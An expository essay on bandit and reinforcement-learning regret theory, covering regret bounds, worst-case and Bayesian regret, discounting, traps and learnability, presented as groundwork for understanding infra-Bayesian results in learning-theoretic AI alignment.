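# Bandit and reinforcement-learning regret theory as preparation for learning-theoretic AI alignment

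## What regret theory studies and why infra-Bayesian claims depend on it

Regret theory is the part of learning theory that measures how much reward a decision-maker loses by not knowing its environment in advance. Regret is the expected reward of a comparison policy, usually the best one for someone who already knew the environment, minus the learner's expected reward. The subject grew out of a problem that William Thompson posed in 1933 while thinking about medical trials, where some patients receive the worse treatment while doctors learn which one is better. It later became known as the "bandit problem", after the slot machine nicknamed the one-armed bandit. Regret is now a standard measure of performance in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and observing the results.

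Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents whose environment is too complicated to model exactly. Many of its main results are regret bounds (upper limits on regret) and learnability theorems (statements that regret becomes negligible for a patient enough agent). Understanding an infra-Bayesian regret bound requires understanding a classical one first. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of expository posts, follows this order, covering classical policies, regret and learnability in its second part and generalising these concepts in its third.

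### A machine with two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers, and each pull either releases a coin or does nothing. The left lever pays with probability 0.5 and the right with probability 0.7. The player doesn't know these numbers. (The example is a cut-down version of one in Gelb (2025), *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, where a bird steps on three levers for seeds.)

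The player is the agent, a pull is an action, and the coin or its absence is an observation. A history is the finite record so far, for instance (left, nothing), (right, coin). A policy is a rule that takes any history and returns a probability distribution over the next action. An environment takes a history and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. The probability of any history is the product of the probabilities that the policy and environment assign to its actions and observations. Suppose the policy picks either lever with equal probability for the first pull, then stays with a lever that has just paid and switches from one that hasn't. The history above has probability 0.5 (choosing left) × 0.5 (left fails) × 1 (switching) × 0.7 (right pays) = 0.175.

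Reward is a number assigned to each outcome, here 1 for a coin and 0 for nothing. Gelb uses loss instead, 1 for nothing and 0 for seeds, so loss is 1 minus reward. The stay-or-switch policy collects an average of 0.6 coins on the first pull and 0.62 on the second, for a total of 1.22. Always pulling the right lever collects an average of 1.4 over the two pulls. The regret of the stay-or-switch policy, compared with always pulling right, is therefore 0.18 coins.

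The two-pull example has a finite horizon. With an infinite horizon the plain sum of rewards can diverge, so authors usually discount rewards, multiplying the reward at step n (counting from 0) by γⁿ for some γ between 0 and 1. They also multiply the whole sum by 1 − γ, which keeps the total between 0 and 1 whenever every reward is in that range. At γ = 0.99 the first hundred pulls carry about 63% of the weight; at γ = 0.999 the first thousand do. An agent with γ closer to 1 gives more weight to the long run, so it can use more pulls to explore.

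### Bandits, episodes and states

A bandit is a learning problem, such as the two-lever machine, in which each round's outcome depends only on the action, or arm, chosen in that round. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, models a bandit as an unknown function from arms to reward distributions, with each reward drawn independently of earlier rounds. Pulling a lever doesn't change the machine, but the player still has to trade off trying the less-used lever against using the one that looks better.

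Gelb mentions a lever for which this doesn't hold. It always pays if it was not the last lever pulled, and pays half the time if it was. If both levers work this way, a player who alternates gets a coin on every pull, while a player who sticks to one lever gets a coin on about half of them. The payout now depends on the history, but only on the last pull. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such cases. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the distribution of the next state from the current state and action alone, and a reward or loss for each step. In this example, the state is the lever pulled last.

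Gelb also proves that every environment is an MDP if the state is the entire history. This doesn't help a learner much, because no history repeats, so the learner can never sample the same state twice. The usefulness of a theorem about MDPs therefore depends on what it assumes about the states, especially how many there are.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state changes by the same kind of rule, but the agent sees only a signal that depends on the state. For example, the machine might have a hidden gear that occasionally switches between loose and tight. Both levers pay nine times in ten when the gear is loose and one time in ten when it is tight. The player sees the coins but not the gear, so a good policy has to treat a run of coins as evidence that the gear is loose.

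In an episodic problem, the machine returns to its initial state after, say, three pulls. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, treat a whole episode as one round of a bandit. An "arm" is then a complete policy for the episode, and the outcome is everything that happened during it. The number of arms grows very quickly with the length of the episode. With two levers and two outcomes, there are 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies for three pulls and 2¹⁰²³ for ten. A regret bound that grows with the number of arms is useless at that size, so results obtained this way need some further structure.

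### Realizability, and what happens without it

No learner can do well on every conceivable machine, so every guarantee comes with a hypothesis class, the set of environments for which it holds. For the plain two-lever machine, the natural class is all pairs of payout probabilities, which form a unit square. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment belongs to the class. It holds for the plain machine but fails for the machine with the hidden gear, because no fixed pair of probabilities describes that machine.

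Classical theory relies heavily on this assumption. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed MDP, a fixed POMDP, or a Bayesian posterior over such models. When the agent's prior gives the truth positive probability (called having a "grain of truth"), a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities of what it will see under the policy it follows, though it may stay wrong about actions it never takes.

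How much harm a failure of realizability does depends on the environment, as two examples from Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) show. An agent watches coin flips, assumes they are independent with some unknown bias, and initially treats all biases as equally likely. After n flips with h heads, it gives the next head probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails. The agent's estimate settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best estimate in its class. Now suppose the flips come in doubling runs: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the agent gives about two thirds probability to the side that will be absent for the whole next run. Its estimate shifts slowly during that run, but the following run switches sides again and is twice as long, so more data never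 fixes the error.

### The learning-theoretic agenda and its doubts

The learning-theoretic agenda is Kosoy's research programme for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers and users intend. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of agents. Kosoy's funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, says the theory is intended for rigorously analysing how unaligned agents could do harm and formally proving that an alignment protocol works under clearly stated assumptions. The UK AI Security Institute has taken up part of this programme. Its *Learning Theory* research agenda includes the open problem of finding learning-theoretic guarantees for agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware, with Kosoy's work as a starting point.

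A proof like that is only as useful as its assumptions are realistic, and realizability looks doubtful for an agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy point out that an exact Markov model of the real world would need an astronomical number of states. Even an agent with an enormous computer would face a second problem. The agent has to compute with each of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation to run than the agent does. But simulating a world that contains the agent takes at least as much computation as simulating the agent alone, so an exact model of that world can't be among the hypotheses. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy also presented this argument as a paradox, in which a person who hears a prediction of what they will do can then do the opposite.

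Other agents cause the same trouble. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes Alice and Bob playing a game whose rules both know. Each assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class H, but a strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may lie outside H. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. The "grain of truth problem" is to find a natural, general class that contains strategies that learn to do well against every member of the class. It remains open despite partial progress.

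These arguments are not quite airtight. A reader of Gelb's essay objected that one can learn things one can't simulate. Suppose a black box takes a graph and reports either the size of its largest clique (a set of points all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a set of points with no joins between them). A learner must find out which. Both sizes are infeasible to compute in general, but a learner who may choose the graph can submit one in which every point is joined to every other, and the answer shows which size the box reports. Someone replied in the same thread that the example was valid but contrived. They thought it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a hypothesis class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but it is a judgement about which classes people can build, and nobody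 in the exchange proved it.

Another option is to accept that the model is wrong and settle for a weaker guarantee. Appel and Kosoy discuss bounds that add a penalty proportional to the distance between the model and the truth. They object that such bounds typically require the model to be nearly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations break down outside particular regions. Agnostic learning makes no assumptions about the environment and requires only that the agent do about as well as the best policy on some list. Kosoy and Pathak report that this usually takes infeasible amounts of data in reinforcement learning.

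### Credal sets and laws

Infra-Bayesianism instead lets a hypothesis leave things out. Its basic object is the credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, used when no single distribution is well justified. With two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. Kosoy's example on AXRP was the interval from 0.3 to 0.45. Applied to the left lever, it means that the chance of a coin lies somewhere in that range, without specifying where. A uniform prior over the interval would be a stronger claim, since it gives a single probability, 0.375, for the next pull. The credal set supports only a guarantee of at least 0.3 coins per pull on average.

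A law is a hypothesis built from such sets. It constrains what the environment may do without fully specifying it, and in a bandit it gives one credal set for each arm. Suppose a law puts the left lever's expected reward between 0.3 and 0.45 and the right lever's between 0.2 and 0.9. The best expected reward an agent can guarantee under this law, its maximin value, is 0.3 per pull, which the agent gets by pulling the left lever. An agent that averaged evenly over the intervals would pull the right lever and expect 0.55.

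Kosoy's thesis gives a less artificial example, controlling the traffic lights in a tiny city with three roads. Each hypothesis fixes the expected amount of through traffic and the expected total of leisure trips to the beach and the cinema. It doesn't fix how the leisure trips split between the two, which may depend on the weather, the films showing, or the light settings themselves. The learner must cope with the two fixed numbers, which it doesn't know at the start, but it never has to predict the split.

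A law can therefore be true of a world that no available model describes exactly. Another of Kosoy's examples on AXRP is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others can be anything, even an uncomputable sequence. An agent can learn and exploit the regular half without understanding the rest. The theory still assumes a weaker form of realizability, namely that the hypothesis class contains some law that the environment obeys. But a law can be true and still guarantee nothing, as with "each lever pays with some probability between 0 and 1," which is true of any such machine. An agent needs laws that are both true and tight enough to be worth learning, and a regret bound cannot settle whether the real world obeys such laws.

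Infra-Bayesian regret measures how far the agent falls short of the maximin value of a law, whereas classical regret usually compares the agent with the best policy for the actual environment. This difference in benchmark accounts for much of what is surprising or easy to misread in the infra-Bayesian results.

### Three levels of checking

The main theorem of Kosoy and Pathak, for example, concerns a family of robust bandits, which are bandits whose hypotheses assign a credal set to each arm. According to the theorem, there is a policy that runs in polynomial time and has regret at most Õ(√T) for every horizon T and every true hypothesis in the class. One can check a claim like this at three levels, which require quite different amounts of mathematics.

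Level 1 is to parse the statement by identifying what each symbol stands for and what the learner's reward is compared with. T is the number of rounds, and the tilde on the O hides logarithmic factors. The reward is compared with T times the maximin value of the true law. If regret is of order √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly like 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds cut the bound on that shortfall to about a tenth.

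Level 2 is to test whether the assumptions and the order of the quantifiers support how people describe the theorem in words. Swapping the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists" can make a claim trivial. "For every two-lever machine there exists a policy with zero regret" is true but useless, because the policy can be to pull whichever lever is better. "There exists a policy that has small regret on every two-lever machine" is a claim about learning. Kosoy and Pathak have the quantifiers in this useful order, but their assumptions are narrow. The arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and the credal sets come from linear constraints that obey a further geometric condition. "Robust bandits are efficiently learnable" would overstate the result, and the paper shows that several small generalisations are NP-hard, meaning that almost certainly no efficient algorithm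 exists for them. Aryal and colleagues' title refers to reinforcement learning agents, but the implementation handles stateless problems with finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't test planning across states.

Level 3 is verifying the proof, which means redoing the inequalities and confirming that every theorem it cites applies where the proof uses it. This level uses most of the classical toolkit and takes by far the most work of the three.

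In the comments on Gelb's introduction to reinforcement learning, readers raised a problem at each level. At Level 1, one noticed that the post defines loss as a function of the whole history but then gives a formula in which it depends only on the latest observation, and the reply corrected the slip. At Level 2, another pointed out that a loss computed from the agent's own actions and observations leaves out most human preferences, since people still care about their children when blindfolded. At Level 3, a third objected to a step in a proof that a certain space of distributions is compact. The step derives the distance between distributions from the Euclidean norm, but that distance is actually half the sum of absolute differences. Both give the same notion of convergence, so the lemma still holds.

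## Regret in one environment, in the worst case and averaged over a prior

Kosoy and Pathak's theorem bounds regret for every hypothesis in a class, while other infra-Bayesian statements use regret averaged over a prior. The two kinds of guarantee can look almost identical when written out, and both are defined using the regret of one policy in one environment.

Take a bandit e whose best arm has mean reward μ*. Over T rounds, a policy π has regret

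R(π, e, T) = Tμ* − E[X₁ + … + X_T],

where X_t is the reward in round t. The comparison policy pulls the best arm every time. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, prove that this equals a sum over arms: each arm's gap (how far its mean falls below μ*) times the expected number of times the policy pulls it. On the two-lever machine the left lever's gap is 0.2. The stay-or-switch policy pulls left with probability 0.5 on the first pull and 0.4 on the second, so its regret is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 coins, the same figure as before.

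Regret defined this way is never negative. It is zero only if the policy is certain to pull a best arm in every round, which a learner can't guarantee. A modest goal is sublinear regret, meaning R(π, e, T)/T tends to zero for every environment e in the class.

### Expected regret and bad luck

Suppose a player pulls each lever once, then always pulls whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the left lever pays on its first pull and the right one doesn't. The right lever's average then stays at zero while the left's stays above it, so the player never pulls the better lever again. Over 1,000 pulls, this mistake costs about 200 coins. It adds only about 30 coins to the expected regret because it happens in 15% of runs.

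Describing individual runs requires a regret that varies between them. Random regret is Tμ* minus the rewards actually received. Pseudo-regret replaces each reward with the mean of the arm pulled, which removes the randomness in the payouts. Always pulling the best lever gives zero pseudo-regret, but over 1,000 pulls the random regret has a standard deviation of about 14 coins. Lattimore and Szepesvári think pseudo-regret is arguably the better measure of a policy's skill.

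Under a high-probability bound, pseudo-regret is at most B with probability at least 1 − δ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, expected regret is then at most B + δT, because pseudo-regret can't exceed T even in the bad runs. A bound on expected regret implies a much weaker high-probability bound. By Markov's inequality, an expected regret of 30 guarantees only that the probability that pseudo-regret is 300 or more is at most 10%.

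The order of quantifiers matters for δ too. If the designer fixes δ in advance, the regret bound can grow as slowly as √log(1/δ) as δ shrinks. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that no single policy can achieve this for every δ, even for bandits with normally distributed rewards. For a one-in-a-million failure probability, √log(1/δ) is 3.7 and log(1/δ) is 13.8. The fixed-δ bound also does not limit regret in the remaining one in a million runs.

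### Bounds with and without gaps

The upper confidence bound policy (UCB) adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. Lattimore and Szepesvári give two regret bounds for it, assuming reward noise has tails no heavier than a standard normal distribution's. In the first, each suboptimal arm with gap Δ contributes at most 3Δ + 16 log(T)/Δ. The second is 8√(kT log T) plus three times the sum of the gaps, where k is the number of arms.

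The gap-free bound follows from the gap-dependent one by splitting the arms at a gap threshold d. Arms with gaps below d add at most dT to the regret in total, however often the policy pulls them. Each remaining arm adds at most 16 log(T)/d, plus the small 3Δ term. Choosing d = √(16k log(T)/T) balances the two main terms and gives the stated bound.

For two arms and a million rounds, the numbers are roughly as follows.

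| Gap | Gap-dependent bound | Gap-free bound | Cost of always pulling the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,100 | 42,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.015 | 14,700 | 42,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.001 | 221,000 | 42,000 | 1,000 |

At a gap of 0.2, the gap-free bound makes the problem look harder than it is. At 0.001, the gap-dependent bound is 221 times the most that any policy could lose. The hard machines have gaps near 0.015, which are small enough to take a long time to detect but large enough for substantial regret to build up in the meantime. The hardest gap shrinks as the number of rounds grows. A policy can therefore have logarithmic regret on every machine and still have a much larger worst-case regret, because the constant in front of the logarithm has no upper limit across the class.

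### The worst case and the average

Worst-case regret is the largest R(π, e, T) over all e in the class. Bayesian regret is the average, Σ p(e) R(π, e, T), where p(e) is the prior weight of e. (For a continuous prior, an integral replaces the sum.)

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can never come back. One leads to a reward of 1 in every round, the other to nothing. The prior gives probability 0.99 to the good door being on the left, and the agent goes left. Its normalised regret is 0 if the good door is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Bayesian regret is therefore 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, while worst-case regret is 1, the maximum. Going left is the best policy under this prior, so more computing power wouldn't help.

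A Bayesian bound does imply something about each environment. No term in the sum is negative, so dropping all but one can only make it smaller. Bayesian regret is therefore at least p(e) R(π, e, T), which rearranges to

R(π, e, T) ≤ (Bayesian regret) / p(e).

For the unlucky door this gives 0.01/0.01 = 1, which is exactly right, so the inequality can't be improved in general. It requires p(e) to be positive. A uniform prior over all pairs of payout probabilities gives each machine weight zero, so we can say only that the machines with regret above x have total prior probability at most (Bayesian regret)/x. The argument also requires regret to be non-negative, which can fail if the agent can beat the benchmark, as it sometimes can when the benchmark is the best fixed action in hindsight.

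A worst-case regret bound, by contrast, also bounds Bayesian regret under every prior. Lattimore and Szepesvári call Bayesian regret less informative for this reason. They take this as a reason to work out the worst-case regret of Bayesian algorithms as well, not as an argument against the algorithms themselves.

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) defines a third quantity with a confusingly similar name, Bayes-optimal regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for someone who knows the prior but not the environment. A policy's Bayesian regret is its Bayes-optimal regret plus the Bayesian regret of that best policy. The agent that goes left has a Bayes-optimal regret of zero and a Bayesian regret of 0.01.

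### The hardest prior

The smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve is the minimax regret. Under suitable conditions it equals the best achievable Bayesian regret under the hardest prior:

min over π of max over e of R(π, e, T) = max over priors of min over π of Bayesian regret.

In the two-door example, an agent that goes left with probability q has regret 1 − q if the good door is on the left and q if it is on the right. Its worst-case regret is the larger of these, which is smallest at q = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. If a prior instead puts probability p on the good door being on the left, the agent does best by choosing the likelier door, and its Bayesian regret is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The hardest prior is p = 1/2, which gives a Bayesian regret of 1/2, equal to the smallest worst-case regret.

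One half of the equality holds unconditionally. The best Bayesian regret under any prior is at most the minimax regret, because an average never exceeds a maximum. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) describes the Bayesian side as a game in which the environment chooses a prior and the agent then responds. Seeing the prior first can't leave the agent worse off, and the other half of the equality is the surprising result that it gives the agent no advantage in this game.

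*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) gives a short proof for finitely many environments, finitely many outcomes and a fixed horizon. There are then only finitely many deterministic policies, so regret can be written as a table with a row for each policy and a column for each environment. A randomised policy assigns probabilities to the rows, a prior assigns probabilities to the columns, and Bayesian regret is the weighted average of the cells. By von Neumann's minimax theorem for matrix games, the lowest achievable worst-case regret equals the lowest achievable Bayesian regret under the hardest prior. This equality depends on randomisation, because an agent that has to pick a door deterministically has a worst-case regret of 1, while the hardest prior still gives a Bayesian regret of 1/2.

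Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the equality for finitely many MDPs with finite state and action spaces, known rewards and a finite horizon. For infinite classes, the textbook proof uses Sion's minimax theorem, which requires the set of priors and the set of policy mixtures to be convex, at least one of them to be compact, and the average regret to be continuous in both the prior and the mixture. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, need only a finite set of actions when regret is measured against the best fixed action in hindsight. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) calls the general conditions mild but warns that such theorems are subtler when the learner gets only partial information.

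The equality shows that a policy with the stated worst-case regret exists, or that policies can come arbitrarily close to it, but it doesn't give a way to find one. Solving for the best policy under the hardest prior isn't enough, because with p = 1/2 every policy for the two doors is Bayes-optimal, including "always go left", whose worst-case regret is 1.

The hardest prior also changes with the horizon. For bandits with k coin-like arms, Lattimore and Szepesvári show that the hardest prior for each T forces Bayesian regret of order √(kT), whereas under any fixed prior the best Bayesian regret grows more slowly than √T. This fits the table above, where the gaps that cause large regret depend on the number of rounds. The equality fails for Bayes-optimal regret. The agent can always reduce this regret to zero if the environment moves first, but not if the agent moves first and two environments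 in the class share no optimal policy.

### From rounds to discount factors

Bandit papers usually add up regret over T rounds, while infra-Bayesian texts often use normalised discounted regret. For bandits the translation is short. Let r(t) be the expected shortfall in round t, counting from 0, and let R(T) = r(0) + … + r(T − 1). Normalised discounted regret is

D(γ) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ r(t), summed over t ≥ 0.

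Replace r(t) with R(t + 1) − R(t) and collect the terms. Each R(T) appears once multiplied by γ^(T−1) and once by −γ^T, so

D(γ) = (1 − γ)² Σ γ^(T−1) R(T), summed over T ≥ 1.

This step is called summation by parts. The numbers (1 − γ)γ^(T−1) are the probabilities that a game lasts exactly T rounds if it has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each one. So D(γ) is 1 − γ times the average of R(T) over the random length T of such a game, which has mean 1/(1 − γ).

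Now suppose that R(T) ≤ C√T for every T. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

D(γ) ≤ (1 − γ) × C × √(1/(1 − γ)) = C√(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9999 this is 0.01C. The average game then lasts 10,000 rounds, and over that many rounds the original bound allows a total regret of 100C, or 0.01C per round.

The derivation uses the bound at every T, so it needs an "anytime" policy, one that doesn't need the horizon as an input. A policy tuned to a known horizon N might incur the maximum regret at every step after N, and then the best guarantee is D(γ) ≤ (1 − γ)C√N + γ^N. With γ = 0.9999 and N = 46,000, the bound is about 0.021C + 0.010. This is often good enough, because the definition of learnability in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* allows a different policy for each γ.

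A bound on discounted regret also gives a bound on total regret. When T = 1/(1 − γ), each of the first T rounds has a discount weight γᵗ of at least 1/e, so R(T) is at most e × T × D(γ). A normalised regret of 0.01 at γ = 0.9999 therefore means that total regret over the first 10,000 rounds is at most about 272.

All of this relies on the best arm being the same for every γ, but in an MDP the best policy can change with γ. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.5 per round forever, or get nothing for ten rounds and then 1 per round forever. The second option is worth γ¹⁰ in normalised terms, so it is better only when γ exceeds about 0.933. Regret at γ = 0.9 and regret at γ = 0.99 are then measured against different policies, so a bound on one doesn't convert directly into a bound on the other.

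### Hypotheses of unequal complexity

Infra-Bayesianism allows a prior over laws and measures regret under each law against that law's maximin value. One reader found it odd to assign probabilities to laws while declining to assign them to the environments within each law.

Kosoy replied that nobody has to, and that the papers on robust bandits prove uniform bounds, which hold for all hypotheses at once. But a uniform bound is typically available only if something limits the complexity of the hypotheses. Complex hypotheses take longer to learn, so without a limit the guarantee has to vary between hypotheses. The bound can include a complexity parameter. Alternatively, one can bound Bayesian regret under a prior that gives complex hypotheses less weight, then divide that bound by each hypothesis's prior weight to get a guarantee for it.

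Kosoy suggests constructing the prior by starting with an intractable prior that favours simple hypotheses and replacing each hypothesis with a tractable law that leaves out some of its detail. One could also use a set of priors over laws. A set containing a single prior gives Bayesian regret, and the set of all priors gives worst-case regret.

This seems a reasonable defence of the definition, but dividing by the prior weight quickly weakens the guarantee as laws take more bits to describe. Suppose a K-bit law has prior weight 2^(−K), and the agent's Bayesian regret is 0.001. The agent's regret is then at most 0.032 for a 5-bit law. For a 10-bit law the bound is 1.024, which is useless because normalised regret never exceeds 1. Guaranteeing 0.01 for a 20-bit law would take a Bayesian regret below 10⁻⁸, and if Bayesian regret falls like √(1 − γ), that means an effective horizon of about 10¹⁶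 rounds. The actual regret could be far lower, because the bound allows for a single law accounting for all of the Bayesian regret, but showing this for a particular law would take a separate bound.

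## When a class of environments can be learned

Learnability requires only that regret shrink to zero as the agent becomes more patient, so a regret bound that is useless for a complex hypothesis at one discount factor may still be enough to prove learnability.

Let D(π, e, γ) be the normalised discounted regret of policy π in environment e with discount factor γ, compared with the best policy for an agent that knows e. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each γ, such that for every e in the class, D(π_γ, e, γ) tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. The policy π_γ may depend on γ but not on e.

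A class can be learnable even if the speed at which regret tends to zero depends on the environment e. Suppose a safe has a keypad with ten digits and an unknown code of unknown length. It gives no reward until the most recent keys pressed spell the code, when it opens and starts giving a reward of 1 per round. An agent can type all the one-digit codes, then all the two-digit codes, and so on. Trying every code of up to three digits takes 10 + 200 + 3,000 = 3,210 presses, which at γ = 0.999999 adds at most about 0.003 to the regret. Longer codes can take more presses, but the number for any given code is fixed, so the regret tends to zero for every code and the class is learnable.

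At the same γ, a learner is very unlikely to find a typical twelve-digit code in time. Someone who knows the code loses only about 0.00001 while typing it, but the learner has an effective horizon of a million presses and a trillion codes to try, so its regret is above 0.999. At higher γ, the same problem occurs with longer codes. Worst-case regret over the class therefore stays close to 1 for every γ near 1, although regret in each single environment tends to zero as γ approaches 1.

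A uniform guarantee requires the worst-case regret over the class to tend to zero. A bound of the form C√(1 − γ) is uniform if the same C works for every environment in the class. For a finite class, if regret tends to zero in each environment, the worst-case regret does too, because it is the maximum of finitely many quantities that tend to zero.

### Heaven and Hell

Some classes can't be learned at any speed. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses an example from Marcus Hutter called HeavenHell. In this environment, an agent that goes left on its first move gets the maximum reward forever, and one that goes right gets nothing forever. A companion environment swaps the two directions. These are the two doors from the discussion of Bayesian regret. Whatever the agent's probability of going left, its regrets in the two environments add up to 1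 at every γ, so they can't both tend to zero. The agent finds out which environment it is in only from the result of its first move, which has already fixed its rewards.

Each environment is learnable on its own, since "go left" has zero regret in one and "go right" has zero regret in the other. The difficulty comes from putting both in the same class.

Hell is a trap, an irreversible situation that keeps normalised regret bounded away from zero. Learnability depends on how long the damage lasts. If the agent moved from hell to heaven after 1,000 rounds, a wrong first move would lose a fraction 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰ of the total reward. That fraction is 63% at γ = 0.999 but only 1% at γ = 0.99999, so the modified pair is learnable.

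A class can contain traps and still be learnable. If going right leads to hell in every environment in the class, the agent can learn to do well by never going right. A reliable sign over the doors would also make the class learnable. The problem arises when the agent can find out which action avoids the trap only by committing to one. Irreversibility alone doesn't prevent learning, since the class with the safe is learnable even though the safe never closes again once it is open.

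*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a post written during a research scholarship, offers the rule of thumb that a class should be learnable if no brief mistake does too much harm in any of its environments. Bandits satisfy this because a bad pull has no effect on later rounds. According to the post, classes of finite-state communicating POMDPs are also learnable. "Communicating" means that for any two hidden states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second with probability 1. The post notes that the real world doesn't fit this description because it contains traps, such as death, that an agent cannot escape.

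### From finite subsets to a countable class

It is often fairly easy to show that an agent can learn finitely many environments. The same post proves that a countable class, one whose members can be listed as e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, is learnable if every finite subset of it is.

The proof combines policies that each learn finitely many environments. For each n, some family of policies πⁿ learns the first n environments. Because this set is finite, there is a threshold gₙ below 1 such that πⁿ has regret at most 1/n in every environment in the set whenever γ is above gₙ. The thresholds can be raised so that they never decrease as n grows and tend to 1. At discount factor γ, the agent uses πⁿ for the largest n whose threshold lies below γ. As γ tends to 1, this n grows without limit. Any given environment eₖ is among the first n once n reaches k, so the agent's regret in eₖ is then at most 1/n,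 which tends to zero.

The theorem is false without countability, which gives every environment a finite position in the list, so that the agent eventually takes each one into account. Suppose the agent guesses the bits of a fixed infinite sequence one at a time, earning 1 for each correct guess and seeing the true bit afterwards. If there are 1,000 candidate sequences, it can guess the next bit given by the majority of those that fit the bits seen so far. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining candidates, so the agent makes at most 9 mistakes, and its regret is at most 9(1 − γ).

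Now let the class contain all infinite sequences of bits. If fair coin flips generate the sequence, every policy guesses half the bits correctly on average, while someone who knows the sequence gets them all. So the regret of any policy, averaged over all sequences, is exactly 1/2 at every γ. Because regret never exceeds 1, this average would tend to zero if the regret on each sequence did. So no family of policies learns the class, even though every finite subset is learnable. Some uncountable classes are learnable, such as the class of all two-lever machines, but proving this takes a different argument.

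### Bayes-optimal policies

A Bayes-optimal policy minimises Bayesian regret under a given prior. A prior over a class of environments is non-dogmatic if it gives every environment in the class positive weight. If a countable class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies for any non-dogmatic prior learn it.

The proof starts with a family π_γ that learns the class and shows that its Bayesian regret tends to zero. To get the regret below 0.01, for example, we split the list of environments at a point where those after it have total prior weight below 0.005. Regret is at most 1, so these contribute less than 0.005. Once γ is close enough to 1, each of the finitely many environments before the split has regret below 0.005, so together they also contribute less than 0.005.

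At each γ, the Bayes-optimal policy has Bayesian regret no higher than that of π_γ, so its Bayesian regret also tends to zero. Its regret in any environment e is at most its Bayesian regret divided by the fixed positive weight p(e), so that regret tends to zero as well.

Because the list is countable, a finite part of it carries almost all of the prior weight, and the final division is possible because each environment has positive weight. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* uses a slightly different argument, which needs a small repair. It supposes that the Bayes-optimal policies fail in some environment and then moves a limit inside an infinite sum. This step requires the regret in every environment to have a limit, but the regret of a policy family that fails to learn might keep oscillating as γ approaches 1. The proof can be repaired by avoiding the limit. If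 regret in e is at least ε for values of γ arbitrarily close to 1, then Bayesian regret is at least p(e) × ε at those values, which is enough to complete the proof.

The theorem can fail if the prior gives an environment zero weight, even when the class has only two environments. Suppose that on one machine the left lever always pays and the right never does, and that on a second machine only the right lever pays. One pull is enough to distinguish them, so the pair is learnable. But if the prior gives the first machine weight 1 and the second weight 0, pulling left forever is Bayes-optimal, and its regret on the second machine is 1.

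Continuous priors can fail in the same way. For example, a class might contain every machine whose left lever pays with some probability between 0.5 and 1 and whose right lever never pays, plus one machine on which only the right lever pays. A uniform prior over the left lever's probability gives that last machine no weight, so pulling left forever is again Bayes-optimal.

The theorem also needs the class to be learnable in the first place, which rules out HeavenHell and its companion. And even where the theorem applies, it gives no rate. *Performance guarantees* adds that Bayes-optimal policies are usually intractable to compute, so theorists prefer results that cover every policy with low regret. (Both theorems carry over to classes of laws, according to the post, with the same proofs.)

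### Learnable classifiers

In classification, the usual definition of "learnable" is uniform. A classifier assigns a label, 0 or 1, to each input. The learner gets m independent examples from an unknown distribution, and its error is the probability of mislabelling a fresh input from that distribution. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines a class of classifiers as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if there are a learner and a function m(ε, δ) such that, given at least m(ε, δ) examples, the learner has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same learner and function must work for every distribution and for every classifier in the class that might have produced the labels.

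A classifier with error above ε fits m examples perfectly with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). In a finite class of N classifiers, the probability that at least one with error above ε fits all m examples is therefore at most N × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to the failure probability δ gives m = ln(N/δ)/ε. For 1,000 classifiers, error 0.01 and failure probability 0.05, this is about 990 examples.

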